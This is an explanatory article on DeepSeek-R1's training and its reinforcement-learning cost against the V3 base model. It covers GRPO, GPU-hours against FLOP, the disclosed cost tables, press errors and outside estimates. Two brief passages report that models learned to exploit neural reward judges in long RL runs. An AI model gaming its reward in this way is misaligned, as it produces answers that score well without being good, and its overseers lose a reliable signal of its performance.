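# What DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning cost compared with its V3 base model

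## How was R1 made from V3, and where does the computing time go?

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so anyone can download and run it.

DeepSeek built R1 on its existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of this second stage at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. The two stages involve different kinds of work, and the chips do one kind less efficiently than the other.

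### The base model

DeepSeek made V3-Base by pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens and a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 graphics processor that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules.

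The model has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts. Most layers hold 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the 37 billion, but the chips' memory still has to hold all 671 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses every weight on every token.

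### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from V3-Base. It trained the simpler one, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model, without first giving it example answers to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on both models, explains that simple rules supplied the scores. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For coding problems, it ran the submitted code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the result inside the right tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long RL runs, and because retraining the judge takes extra computing time.

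R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were unpleasant to read, mixing English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. R1 was meant to fix these problems. Its training alternates RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The table lists the training stages in order, with each model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. "Dev" marks the intermediate versions.

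| Model | Starting weights | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL with rule-based rewards | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of worked answers | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1 | RL on reasoning, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% |
| R1 | R1-Dev3 | RL on reasoning and general requests, with preference rewards near the end | 79.8% |

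The preference rewards in the last row come from models trained to predict which answers people would find helpful or safe. DeepSeek used them only in the final part of the run because longer use led R1 to exploit the reward models, as DeepSeek had feared.

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base for both rounds of SFT (second column), so the released R1 contains no weights from R1-Zero or Dev2. Instead, DeepSeek used text generated by those models as training data. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes the process. To make the first SFT set, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest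 to match, and people checked the result. For the second set, DeepSeek used Dev2 in the same way on a larger scale, producing about 600,000 reasoning samples. The other 200,000 samples in that set cover writing, translation and other general tasks, and some of them come straight from V3's own SFT data.

R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero, so R1's cost should include R1-Zero's. DeepSeek's total does include it.

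(The borrowing also ran the other way. The finished chat model called DeepSeek-V3, as opposed to V3-Base, learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-series model. Only V3-Base stands upstream of everything else.)

The SFT runs themselves use little compute. The 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. Even three passes over them come to less than 0.1% of the tokens in V3's pretraining. If the second stage uses a lot of compute, it does so in the RL.

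### One cycle of GRPO

DeepSeek's RL algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A cycle begins with a question. The current model writes a group of answers to it, sixteen in R1's case, with some randomness so that they differ. The rules score each answer. The algorithm then turns each score into an "advantage", which measures how much better the answer did than its neighbours:

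advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the weights to make every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in those with a negative one. To keep the changes small, it caps the gain from moving an answer's probability too far in a single update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed from time to time.

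Take a group of four answers, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four also used the right tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and drops out when the mean comes off. (The exact numbers depend on which textbook formula for the standard deviation one uses, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises. The other common formula gives ±0.87.)

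If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean falls to 0.25, the correct answer gets +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so their scores contribute nothing to training, even though generating the answers took just as much computing time.

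The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also compares an answer's reward with an expected reward, but it gets the expectation from a second neural network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so for R1 it would have meant holding and updating a second network about the size of V3. Predicting the reward is also hard when answers are long, because a reasoning model may write down a mistake and correct it much later. GRPO uses the group's average score as the expectation instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two, leaving the model in training and the reference copy.

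GRPO saves money and trouble more than it improves quality. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO also tends to need more answers per question, because it compares each answer with the group's average, which is only useful if the group is reasonably large. Some of the work therefore moves from training a second network to generating text.

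### GPU-hours, FLOP and utilisation

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. DeepSeek counts in H800 hours and prices them at $2 each. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, so a FLOP count measures the computation done, however long it took. Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP requires the utilisation, which is the fraction of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves.

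A GPU-hour at 10% utilisation costs the same $2 as one at 40% but performs a quarter of the arithmetic. If RL uses its chips less fully than pretraining does, the ratio of RL to pretraining will be higher in GPU-hours than in FLOP, so any comparison of the two stages has to state its unit.

Reports of utilisation should also state the peak speed used as the denominator. Zhao and colleagues report 39% to 44% for V3's training, depending on how one counts the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 23% for the same pretraining. Most of the difference arises because Zhao and colleagues divided by the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI divided by the higher peak for 8-bit numbers, the format V3 used for much of its arithmetic.

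### Why writing answers takes so long

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight they fetch from memory on many of them. During generation, the model must choose each token before it can start on the next. For every new token, the chips must read the weights again, along with a cache of stored results for the answer so far, and then do only a little arithmetic with them. Memory speed is therefore usually the limit, and the arithmetic units are partly idle.

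The remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that the GPU reads the weights once for all of them at each step. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calculates that, for a 110-billion-parameter model, going from 1 sequence to 32 makes a training pass take 32 times as long but a generation step only 2.32 times as long. Memory limits how many answers can be generated at once, because each answer in progress needs its own cache.

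Uneven answer lengths add to the waste. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answers are done. The open model Olmo 3 produced answers that averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that simple batching would have wasted up to 54% of the computing.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each RL step. The paper's own tests, with shorter answers, gave 49% to 58%. The Olmo 3 team used about five times as much computing for generation as for training with its 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much with its 7-billion-parameter model.

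None of these is a measurement of R1, and DeepSeek's cost table does not separate generation from weight updates. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which would push up generation's share of the computing time. Two features of V3 could push it down. Its attention mechanism compresses the cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama, but requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI argues that with long contexts this makes arithmetic the bottleneck instead of memory. DeepSeek also had the model guess an extra token ahead and then check the guess, which sped up generation about 1.8 times in its public service.

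DeepSeek's published speeds allow a rough comparison between pretraining and generating text. V3's pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each H800 generates about 1,850 tokens per second when DeepSeek serves its models to users. But a pretraining token takes about six operations per active parameter (two to make the prediction, four to work out the correction), and a generated token takes only two. By this count, a generating chip does about 40% as much arithmetic per second as a pretraining one, though including V3's heavy attention would close much of the gap. RL probably did worse than this, because a public service has a steady stream of requests and never has to wait for the last answer in a batch. It seems fairly safe to say that R1's chips did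 less arithmetic per second when generating than V3's did in pretraining, but the size of the gap is a guess.

### What the training bought

During its RL run, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over sixteen attempts at each question, it reached 86.7%. This result was striking in early 2025 but is ordinary now. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.9% on the 2026 contest.

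The number may partly reflect memorization. The contest took place in early 2024, and V3-Base's training text runs to July of that year, so it could include the questions. DeepSeek deleted passages that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that paraphrases may have survived. Memorization is unlikely to explain much of the gain, though, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff.

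The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final 77.9%, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model had a 15.6% chance of answering each question correctly, about 93% of its groups of sixteen would include at least one correct answer. At a 1% chance, only 15% would, and most of the computing time spent generating answers would be wasted. These figures are illustrative, since real questions vary in difficulty, but they may help explain why RL on a strong base model can take little computing time. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in V3-Base's pretraining text for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions before RL.

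## What did DeepSeek disclose, and what do its figures leave out?

DeepSeek published V3's cost in the technical report that accompanied the model in December 2024, and R1's cost almost nine months later. R1 itself was released on 20 January 2025, according to the release list of DeepSeek (2025). The accompanying preprint described the training stages but gave no GPU-hours or dollar figures.

Before DeepSeek published a cost for R1's reinforcement learning (RL), people tended to cite V3's $5.6 million instead. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, public discussion frequently confused R1's pretraining with its RL, which Epoch AI estimated cost about $1 million. DeepSeek first published its own figure on 17 September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and repeated it in January 2026 in a revised version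 of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. The whole disclosure is one paragraph and a small table.

### The two cost tables

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek divides V3's cost into three parts (K stands for thousand, M for million):

| V3 | Pretraining | Context extension | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU-hours | 2,664K | 119K | 5K | 2,788K |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.328M | $0.238M | $0.01M | $5.576M |

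Pretraining makes up 96% of the total and took about 54 days on the 2,048-chip cluster. Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. The post-training column covers the SFT and RL that produced the V3 chat model, so it isn't part of the cost of R1's base model, but at $10,000 it barely changes the total.

The table for R1 has the same form:

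| R1 | R1-Zero | SFT data creation | R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU-hours | 101K | 5K | 41K | 147K |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $202K | $10K | $82K | $294K |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number of chips for roughly 80 hours. The table follows from these numbers:

512 × 198 = 101,376 GPU-hours

512 × 80 = 40,960 GPU-hours

The 5K GPU-hours for data bring the total to about 147K. DeepSeek gives the length of R1's run as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". The table evidently uses 80 hours, but four full days are 96, which would add about 8,000 GPU-hours and $16,000.

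DeepSeek supplied both the hours and the totals, so the match is not independent evidence. It does show that DeepSeek multiplied chips by elapsed time, so the total includes any time the chips spent idle. V3's full cluster would have taken three days to use 147K GPU-hours, compared with 57 days for V3 itself.

The 5,000 GPU hours for SFT data look plausible. Each H800 generates 1,850 tokens per second in DeepSeek's public service, so 5,000 hours would yield about 33 billion tokens. That is roughly eight times the length of the reasoning samples DeepSeek kept from Dev2, which allows for many rejected answers.

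R1's 41K hours are harder to interpret because DeepSeek does not split them between SFT and RL. If they include SFT, it probably took a small share. Two or three passes over the 4.3 billion tokens of the larger SFT set would take about 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. Even at half that speed, about 36K hours would remain for RL. With R1-Zero's hours added, RL would account for about 137K to 140K of the 147K total. DeepSeek also trained two reward models for R1's last stage, and it is unclear whether the 41K includes that training.

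### Four ratios from the same tables

R1's RL compute can be calculated from these tables as either about 5% or under 4% of pretraining compute, depending on what is included in the numerator and denominator. All ratios here are in GPU-hours.

| Later stage | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (101K) | V3's pretraining (2,664K) | 3.8% |
| R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 (147K) | All of V3 (2,788K) | 5.3% |
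| R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 (147K) | V3 and R1 combined (2,935K) | 5.0% |
| SFT data and R1, without R1-Zero (46K) | V3's pretraining (2,664K) | 1.7% |

The published ratios fit this table. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75%, which is R1-Zero's hours, rounded to 100,000, divided by the hours for pretraining alone. This is a share of chip time, although the paper describes it as a share of pretraining compute. The share in FLOP is probably smaller.

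The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the figure as "about 5%", which could be either 5.0% or 5.3%. It describes this as a share of overall compute, which fits 5.0% better. The book also counts all 147K hours as RL training, which is slightly too many because 5K went to creating SFT data and perhaps a few thousand more to SFT itself.

The 5.3% figure best measures how much DeepSeek spent beyond V3 to get R1, since R1 depended on R1-Zero's output. The 3.8% figure is more useful for estimating what a single long RL run on a strong base model takes. The 1.7% figure is roughly what R1 would have cost a lab that already had R1-Zero. Other labs can start from R1-Zero because DeepSeek published its weights too.

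### Errors in the press

Several news reports treated $294,000 as the cost of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented it as the cost of training the model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, which carried a Reuters report, set it beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost his company much more than $100 million. The report described training costs as the expense of running chips for weeks or months over vast amounts of text and code, which is a fair description of pretraining, a cost the $294,000 excludes.

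With V3 included, the total is $5.87 million, twenty times the figure for R1 alone. This is still far below Altman's $100 million, but he did not give a breakdown, so his figure may cover things that DeepSeek's does not.

Some outlets were clearer about V3's cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out that the sum excludes the much larger cost of V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, noted that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading still gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000.

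CTV News and TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* also wrongly paired the $294,000 with 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost only $82,000. Most of the rest of the $294,000 is for R1-Zero's 198 hours of training.

DeepSeek's table uses the name DeepSeek-R1 for two different costs, which makes them easy to confuse. The caption gives the training cost of DeepSeek-R1 as the total, $294,000, but the column headed DeepSeek-R1 lists $82,000.

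### Experiments and failed runs

Both tables give final-run costs, meaning the computing cost of the runs that produced the released models. Directly below V3's dollar figure, DeepSeek notes that the figure leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without some feature to see what the feature contributes.

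The V3 report gives enough detail to estimate how much compute some of these tests used. To check two of V3's design choices, DeepSeek trained four small models on 1.33 trillion tokens each and four larger ones on 540 or 578 billion tokens each. The small models used 2.4 billion parameters per token and the larger ones 20.9 billion. If compute is estimated as active parameters times tokens, the eight runs used about 11% as much as V3's pretraining. At V3's efficiency, they would have taken about 290,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the total for R1. The estimate is rough and covers only tests that DeepSeek published.

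For R1, DeepSeek reports that it first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older generation of Nvidia chip, and scaled up when the results looked promising. It does not report the hours for this work, and the cost table excludes them because it covers only H800 hours.

The R1 papers describe other work that the table doesn't include. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of just the result, but had trouble defining a step and judging whether it was right. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind game-playing programs like AlphaGo, in which a second model guides a search through partial answers. But there were too many continuations at each point, and the guiding model was hard to train. The company also fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's 800,000 SFT samples and released them alongside R1.

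One of these experiments was probably large. DeepSeek wanted to know whether a smaller model could get as far through RL alone, so it applied the R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers in each. The result scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for a Qwen model of the same size that had simply imitated R1's samples. R1-Zero's own training curves also run to about 10,000 steps, and a model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters does nearly as much arithmetic per token as V3 does with 37 billion. Unless the answers were much shorter, this single comparison took computing on the same scale as R1-Zero, the largest item in the table. (It may have been the 30-billion-parameter preparatory model, in which case it ran on the A100s.)

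The number of attempts R1-Zero took is also unknown. DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining never had to go back to an earlier saved version, so that figure leaves out no false starts, but it makes no such statement about the RL. Experience elsewhere suggests that repeat runs are normal. *Olmo 3* describes running each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, because RL theory offers little guidance on choosing them. Testing the intermediate versions also took a larger share of the chips than in pretraining, since reasoning models write long answers. The paper cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual single-figure cost, but reports elapsed days for its own model instead, as a more representative measure.

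Because of these omissions, both totals are lower than what the research cost. The effect on the ratio is less clear. If RL needs more trial and error than pretraining, relative to the size of its final run, the true ratio is above 5.3%. But V3's eight published ablations alone cost more than everything in R1's table, so the true ratio could also be lower.

### The $1.6 billion estimate

Neither table includes salaries or hardware purchases. DeepSeek's $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and the company mostly runs its own data centres. A different price would change the dollar totals but not the ratio. At $3 an hour, R1 would cost $441,000, still 5.3% of V3's $8.4 million.

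The best-known attempt to measure the larger sum is *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published eleven days after R1 appeared. It estimates about $1.6 billion in capital spending on DeepSeek's servers and another $944 million in operating costs. The analysis assumes access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and many H20s, a less powerful version for the Chinese market.

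These estimates cover a whole fleet of chips, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it. The two use the chips for trading, research and serving models to the public, as well as for training. The make-up of the fleet is also disputed. CTV News reported that US officials said DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s after the export ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

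Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure wrong, comparing it to presenting one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, yet Anthropic had to raise billions because a lab also pays for experiments, data and staff. DeepSeek had about 150 employees at the time and reportedly offered promising candidates salaries of more than $1.3 million, each enough to pay for R1's final runs four times over.

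A final-run cost is roughly what someone who already had the recipe, the data and the code would pay to rent chips and run the training again. It was never meant to cover the omitted costs, and DeepSeek stated the limits of the V3 figure next to the figure itself. The criticism of the headlines is valid, but it does not show that DeepSeek's arithmetic was wrong.

Adding $1.6 billion in servers to $5.6 million in rent would count some of the hardware twice, because a rental price already includes a share of what the owner paid for the chip. Chip time is a better comparison. If SemiAnalysis's count of 10,000 H800s is right, those chips provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. The final runs of V3 and R1 together used 3.4% of that, and the share would be smaller if DeepSeek's other chips were counted. DeepSeek has not published how the rest was divided among experiments, serving users, trading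 and idle time.

Patel and colleagues also thought the R1 preprint omitted a compute figure because it would have revealed more GPUs than DeepSeek had publicly suggested. The later disclosure does not support this for the final runs, which needed 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described in the V3 report. The theory could still be right about the experiments.

### Where the two budgets overlap

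The costs of V3 and R1, which the tables so far list separately, are not quite independent, because each project used the other's output.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 chat model on 1.5 million examples. For the reasoning examples, it started with answers from an internal R1 model, which were accurate but too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train "expert" models for areas such as mathematics and code, until their answers combined R1's self-checking with a more concise style. These models then generated the reasoning examples for V3.

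In a test on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, training on the experts' data raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, from 74.6% to 83.2% and about doubled the average length of its answers.

In the other direction, the V3 chat model helped make R1 by rewriting R1-Zero's solutions and judging whether some of Dev2's answers were correct. V2.5 also helped by generating test cases for programming problems, but neither table includes the cost of training it.

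The overlap in the published numbers barely affects the ratio. Moving all 5K GPU-hours of V3's post-training to R1's side would raise it from 5.3% to 5.5%. The expert models' training is harder to account for. DeepSeek mentions hundreds of RL steps for them, and R1-Zero averaged about 10 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, one expert with 300 steps would take 3,000 GPU-hours, and V3's 5K already has to cover the chat model's own SFT and RL. Either the experts' steps took far fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero's, which is possible if their answers were short, or their RL training is missing from both tables.

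## How well did outside estimates match the disclosed figures?

DeepSeek didn't disclose the cost of R1's RL until eight months after the model's release, so outsiders had to estimate it. The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil, was about $1 million. DeepSeek's own figure was $294,000. Erdil's estimate was that close partly by luck. He overestimated the amount of computation roughly fifty-fold and the efficiency of the chips roughly tenfold, and the second error cancelled much of the first.

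### Erdil's calculation

In his January 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil multiplied six numbers:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The first four give about 2 trillion generated tokens. Erdil read the number of steps and the average answer length off the training curves in the R1 preprint. The 8 FLOP per parameter per token include 4 for generating the token and 4 for computing the weight update. Generation normally takes 2, but Erdil doubled that because V3's attention mechanism needs a lot of arithmetic on long answers.

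The preprint did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Erdil took both from DeepSeek's earlier work. He called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation and thought that 512 questions per step, which would have halved the result, was quite plausible.

To convert FLOP to dollars, he assumed RL used the chips as efficiently as pretraining did. At V3's rate, 6 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million. He checked this estimate against DeepSeek's prices for V3. Two trillion tokens would have cost $2.2 million at the list price of $1.10 per million tokens, or $600,000 at the discounted price, so $1 million looked reasonable.

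This estimate covered only R1-Zero. R1 needed more RL, and Erdil thought a cautious estimate would double the total. He stayed at $1 million for everything after V3 because the batch size he assumed might be too high, and he thought his estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low. His figure was about 3.4 times the disclosed cost of the whole second stage and five times the disclosed cost of R1-Zero alone.

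Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote about RL costs that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that RL spending was still small at every company and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." R1's $294,000 falls between those amounts, but that doesn't make the remark a successful prediction, because the amounts might not describe any particular model, as Josh You cautioned in a May 2025 article for Epoch AI. Amodei claimed more specifically that making R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, and the disclosure supports this.

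### Counting again with DeepSeek's settings

The revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the numbers that Erdil had to guess. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5.3 million answers

Erdil's inputs imply 524 million answers. DeepSeek has not published a FLOP count for R1's reinforcement learning or an overall average answer length, so the table below applies Erdil's formula to three possible lengths. For comparison, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 FLOP × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens).

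| Assumed average length | Tokens generated | FLOP | Ratio to pretraining, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 0.6 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| 12,000 tokens | 64 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.6% |

The middle row's average answer length of 8,000 tokens may be too high. Erdil estimated from the original curves that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and reached around 8,000 by the end. The published run lasted longer. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and their length jumped. But if answers averaged 4,000 tokens up to that point, they would have had to average about 23,000 afterwards for the overall average to reach 8,000.

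On the other hand, 8 FLOP is probably too low. In Erdil's formula, training reuses the calculations made during generation. But most updates use answers written by a slightly older version of the model, so training has to process each answer again, which adds about 2 FLOP. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also describes a separate pass through the reference model, which adds about 2 more. With 12 FLOP and an average of 6,000 tokens, the total is 1.4 × 10²², almost the same as in the middle row. So 0.4% is a reasonable central estimate, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

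R1's own RL steps are harder to count because DeepSeek gives 1,700 steps for the final RL stage but no number for the earlier one, which produced Dev2. At R1-Zero's average of just under 10 GPU-hours per step, the final stage would take about 17,000 of the 41,000 GPU-hours listed for R1. After a small allowance for SFT, the remaining GPU-hours would cover roughly 2,000 steps in the earlier stage.

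### Two errors in opposite directions

The next table compares Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero with the middle row above and with the disclosed GPU-hours.

| | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's settings and hours | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 times |
| Tokens | 2.1 trillion | 43 billion | 49 times |
| FLOP | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 49 times |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10 times |
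| GPU-hours | 500,000 | 101,000 | 5 times |

GPU-hours are FLOP divided by FLOP per GPU-hour, so overestimating FLOP by a factor of 49 and FLOP per GPU-hour by a factor of 10 makes the GPU-hour estimate about 5 times too high. If Erdil had used the more accurate step count, batch size and answer length behind the middle row but kept his assumption about efficiency, he would have estimated about $20,000 for R1-Zero, which is a tenth of the real cost and further off than his actual estimate.

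Erdil may have greatly overestimated the number of answers because he misunderstood "batch size". In the R1 paper, DeepSeek uses the term for the number of answers, so 32 questions with 16 answers each make a batch of 512. Erdil took the batch size of 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work as the number of questions and multiplied it by 64 answers per question. If the 1,024 was already the number of answers, he should not have multiplied it by 64. Without that factor, his formula gives 33 billion tokens, which is within the range in the first table.

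Erdil considered whether RL might use the chips inefficiently. He calculated that RL would cost about as much as pretraining only if utilisation fell to around 5%, a fifth of the pretraining level, which he thought unrealistic. By the same measure, R1-Zero's utilisation seems to have been about 2%. His conclusion that RL cost far less than pretraining still held, because RL required so much less arithmetic.

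His price check failed for a similar reason. Dividing R1-Zero's $202,000 cost by 43 billion tokens gives $4.70 per million, more than four times what DeepSeek charged the public for V3's output. The $4.70 includes the cost of updating the weights, but generating text for RL probably still cost much more per token than generating it for customers.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, but only about 0.4% as many FLOP. As a share of FLOP, the 3.75% figure in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is about ten times too high.

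### Where the chip time went

DeepSeek has not published a timing breakdown for the run, so any explanation of the low utilisation is an inference from the settings.

Slow generation alone doesn't explain how many GPU-hours DeepSeek used. At the speed of DeepSeek's public service, 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, generating 43 billion tokens would take about 6,400 GPU-hours. Training on them at V3's pretraining speed would take another 7,700, and running the reference model over them perhaps 2,600. The total is about 17,000 GPU-hours, a sixth of what DeepSeek used.

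Waiting for long answers could explain much of the rest. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once and then split them into 16 batches, one for each training step. The run had 650 cycles of generating and training, averaging 18 minutes each. Erdil estimated that DeepSeek generated each answer at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an 8,000-token answer takes under three minutes, but a 32,768-token answer takes about 11 minutes and a 65,536-token answer about 22.

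If at least one answer in every cycle ran to the limit, generation would have taken about 143 of the run's 198 hours, and many chips would have been mostly idle for most of that time. This is an extreme case. DeepSeek doesn't report how many answers reached the limit, and predicting tokens ahead may have made generation faster than 50 tokens per second. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, gives a much lower speed of 20 tokens per second for DeepSeek's public service. R1-Zero can't have been that slow if many cycles included a full-length answer, because one such answer would have taken 27 minutes.

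Erdil's own check of the running time supports the same conclusion. He multiplied 8,000 rounds of generation by 4,000 tokens and found that, at 50 tokens per second, the run would take seven to eight days. It actually took just over eight. He noted that the calculation would be consistent with a run of similar length on DeepSeek's full cluster of 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek used only 512. More chips would have done little to speed up the longest answers, which may be one reason DeepSeek didn't use the full cluster.

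Each chip also generated few answers at once, because 8,192 answers spread over 512 chips is 16 per chip, and that number falls as the shorter answers finish. The chips therefore read many weights from memory but do very little arithmetic with them. V3's mixture-of-experts design makes this worse, because each routed expert handles only about a thirty-second of the tokens. DeepSeek reduced the problem by spreading the experts across many machines and keeping extra copies of the busiest ones.

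DeepSeek's system also spends time swapping models. After each phase of a cycle, it moves the model from the GPUs' memory to main memory or disk, then loads what the next phase needs. Each minute this takes per cycle would add about 11 hours to the run. Scoring the answers probably added less time, because the system runs the code tests while other work continues.

Patel and AJ describe similar losses at other labs, including the gap between the first and last finished answers and the time it takes to send new weights to the chips that generate text. Some later methods try to avoid this waiting. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* runs generation and training at the same time and interrupts answers that get too long.

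### A mismatch in the number of questions

Most of the published settings are consistent with one another. For example, the 8,192 answers in a cycle make exactly 16 batches of 512. However, the size of the question set is inconsistent with the other settings.

DeepSeek says R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through all the training questions. At 32 questions per step, the run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Dividing by 1.6 gives 208,000 different questions.

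The supplement lists far fewer questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, for a total of 80,000. It also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which may already be included in the coding total. If they are separate, the total is 88,000, and R1-Zero's training would have been 3.8 epochs. Adding the 66,000 general questions and 12,000 safety questions that DeepSeek used for R1 would bring the total to only 166,000.

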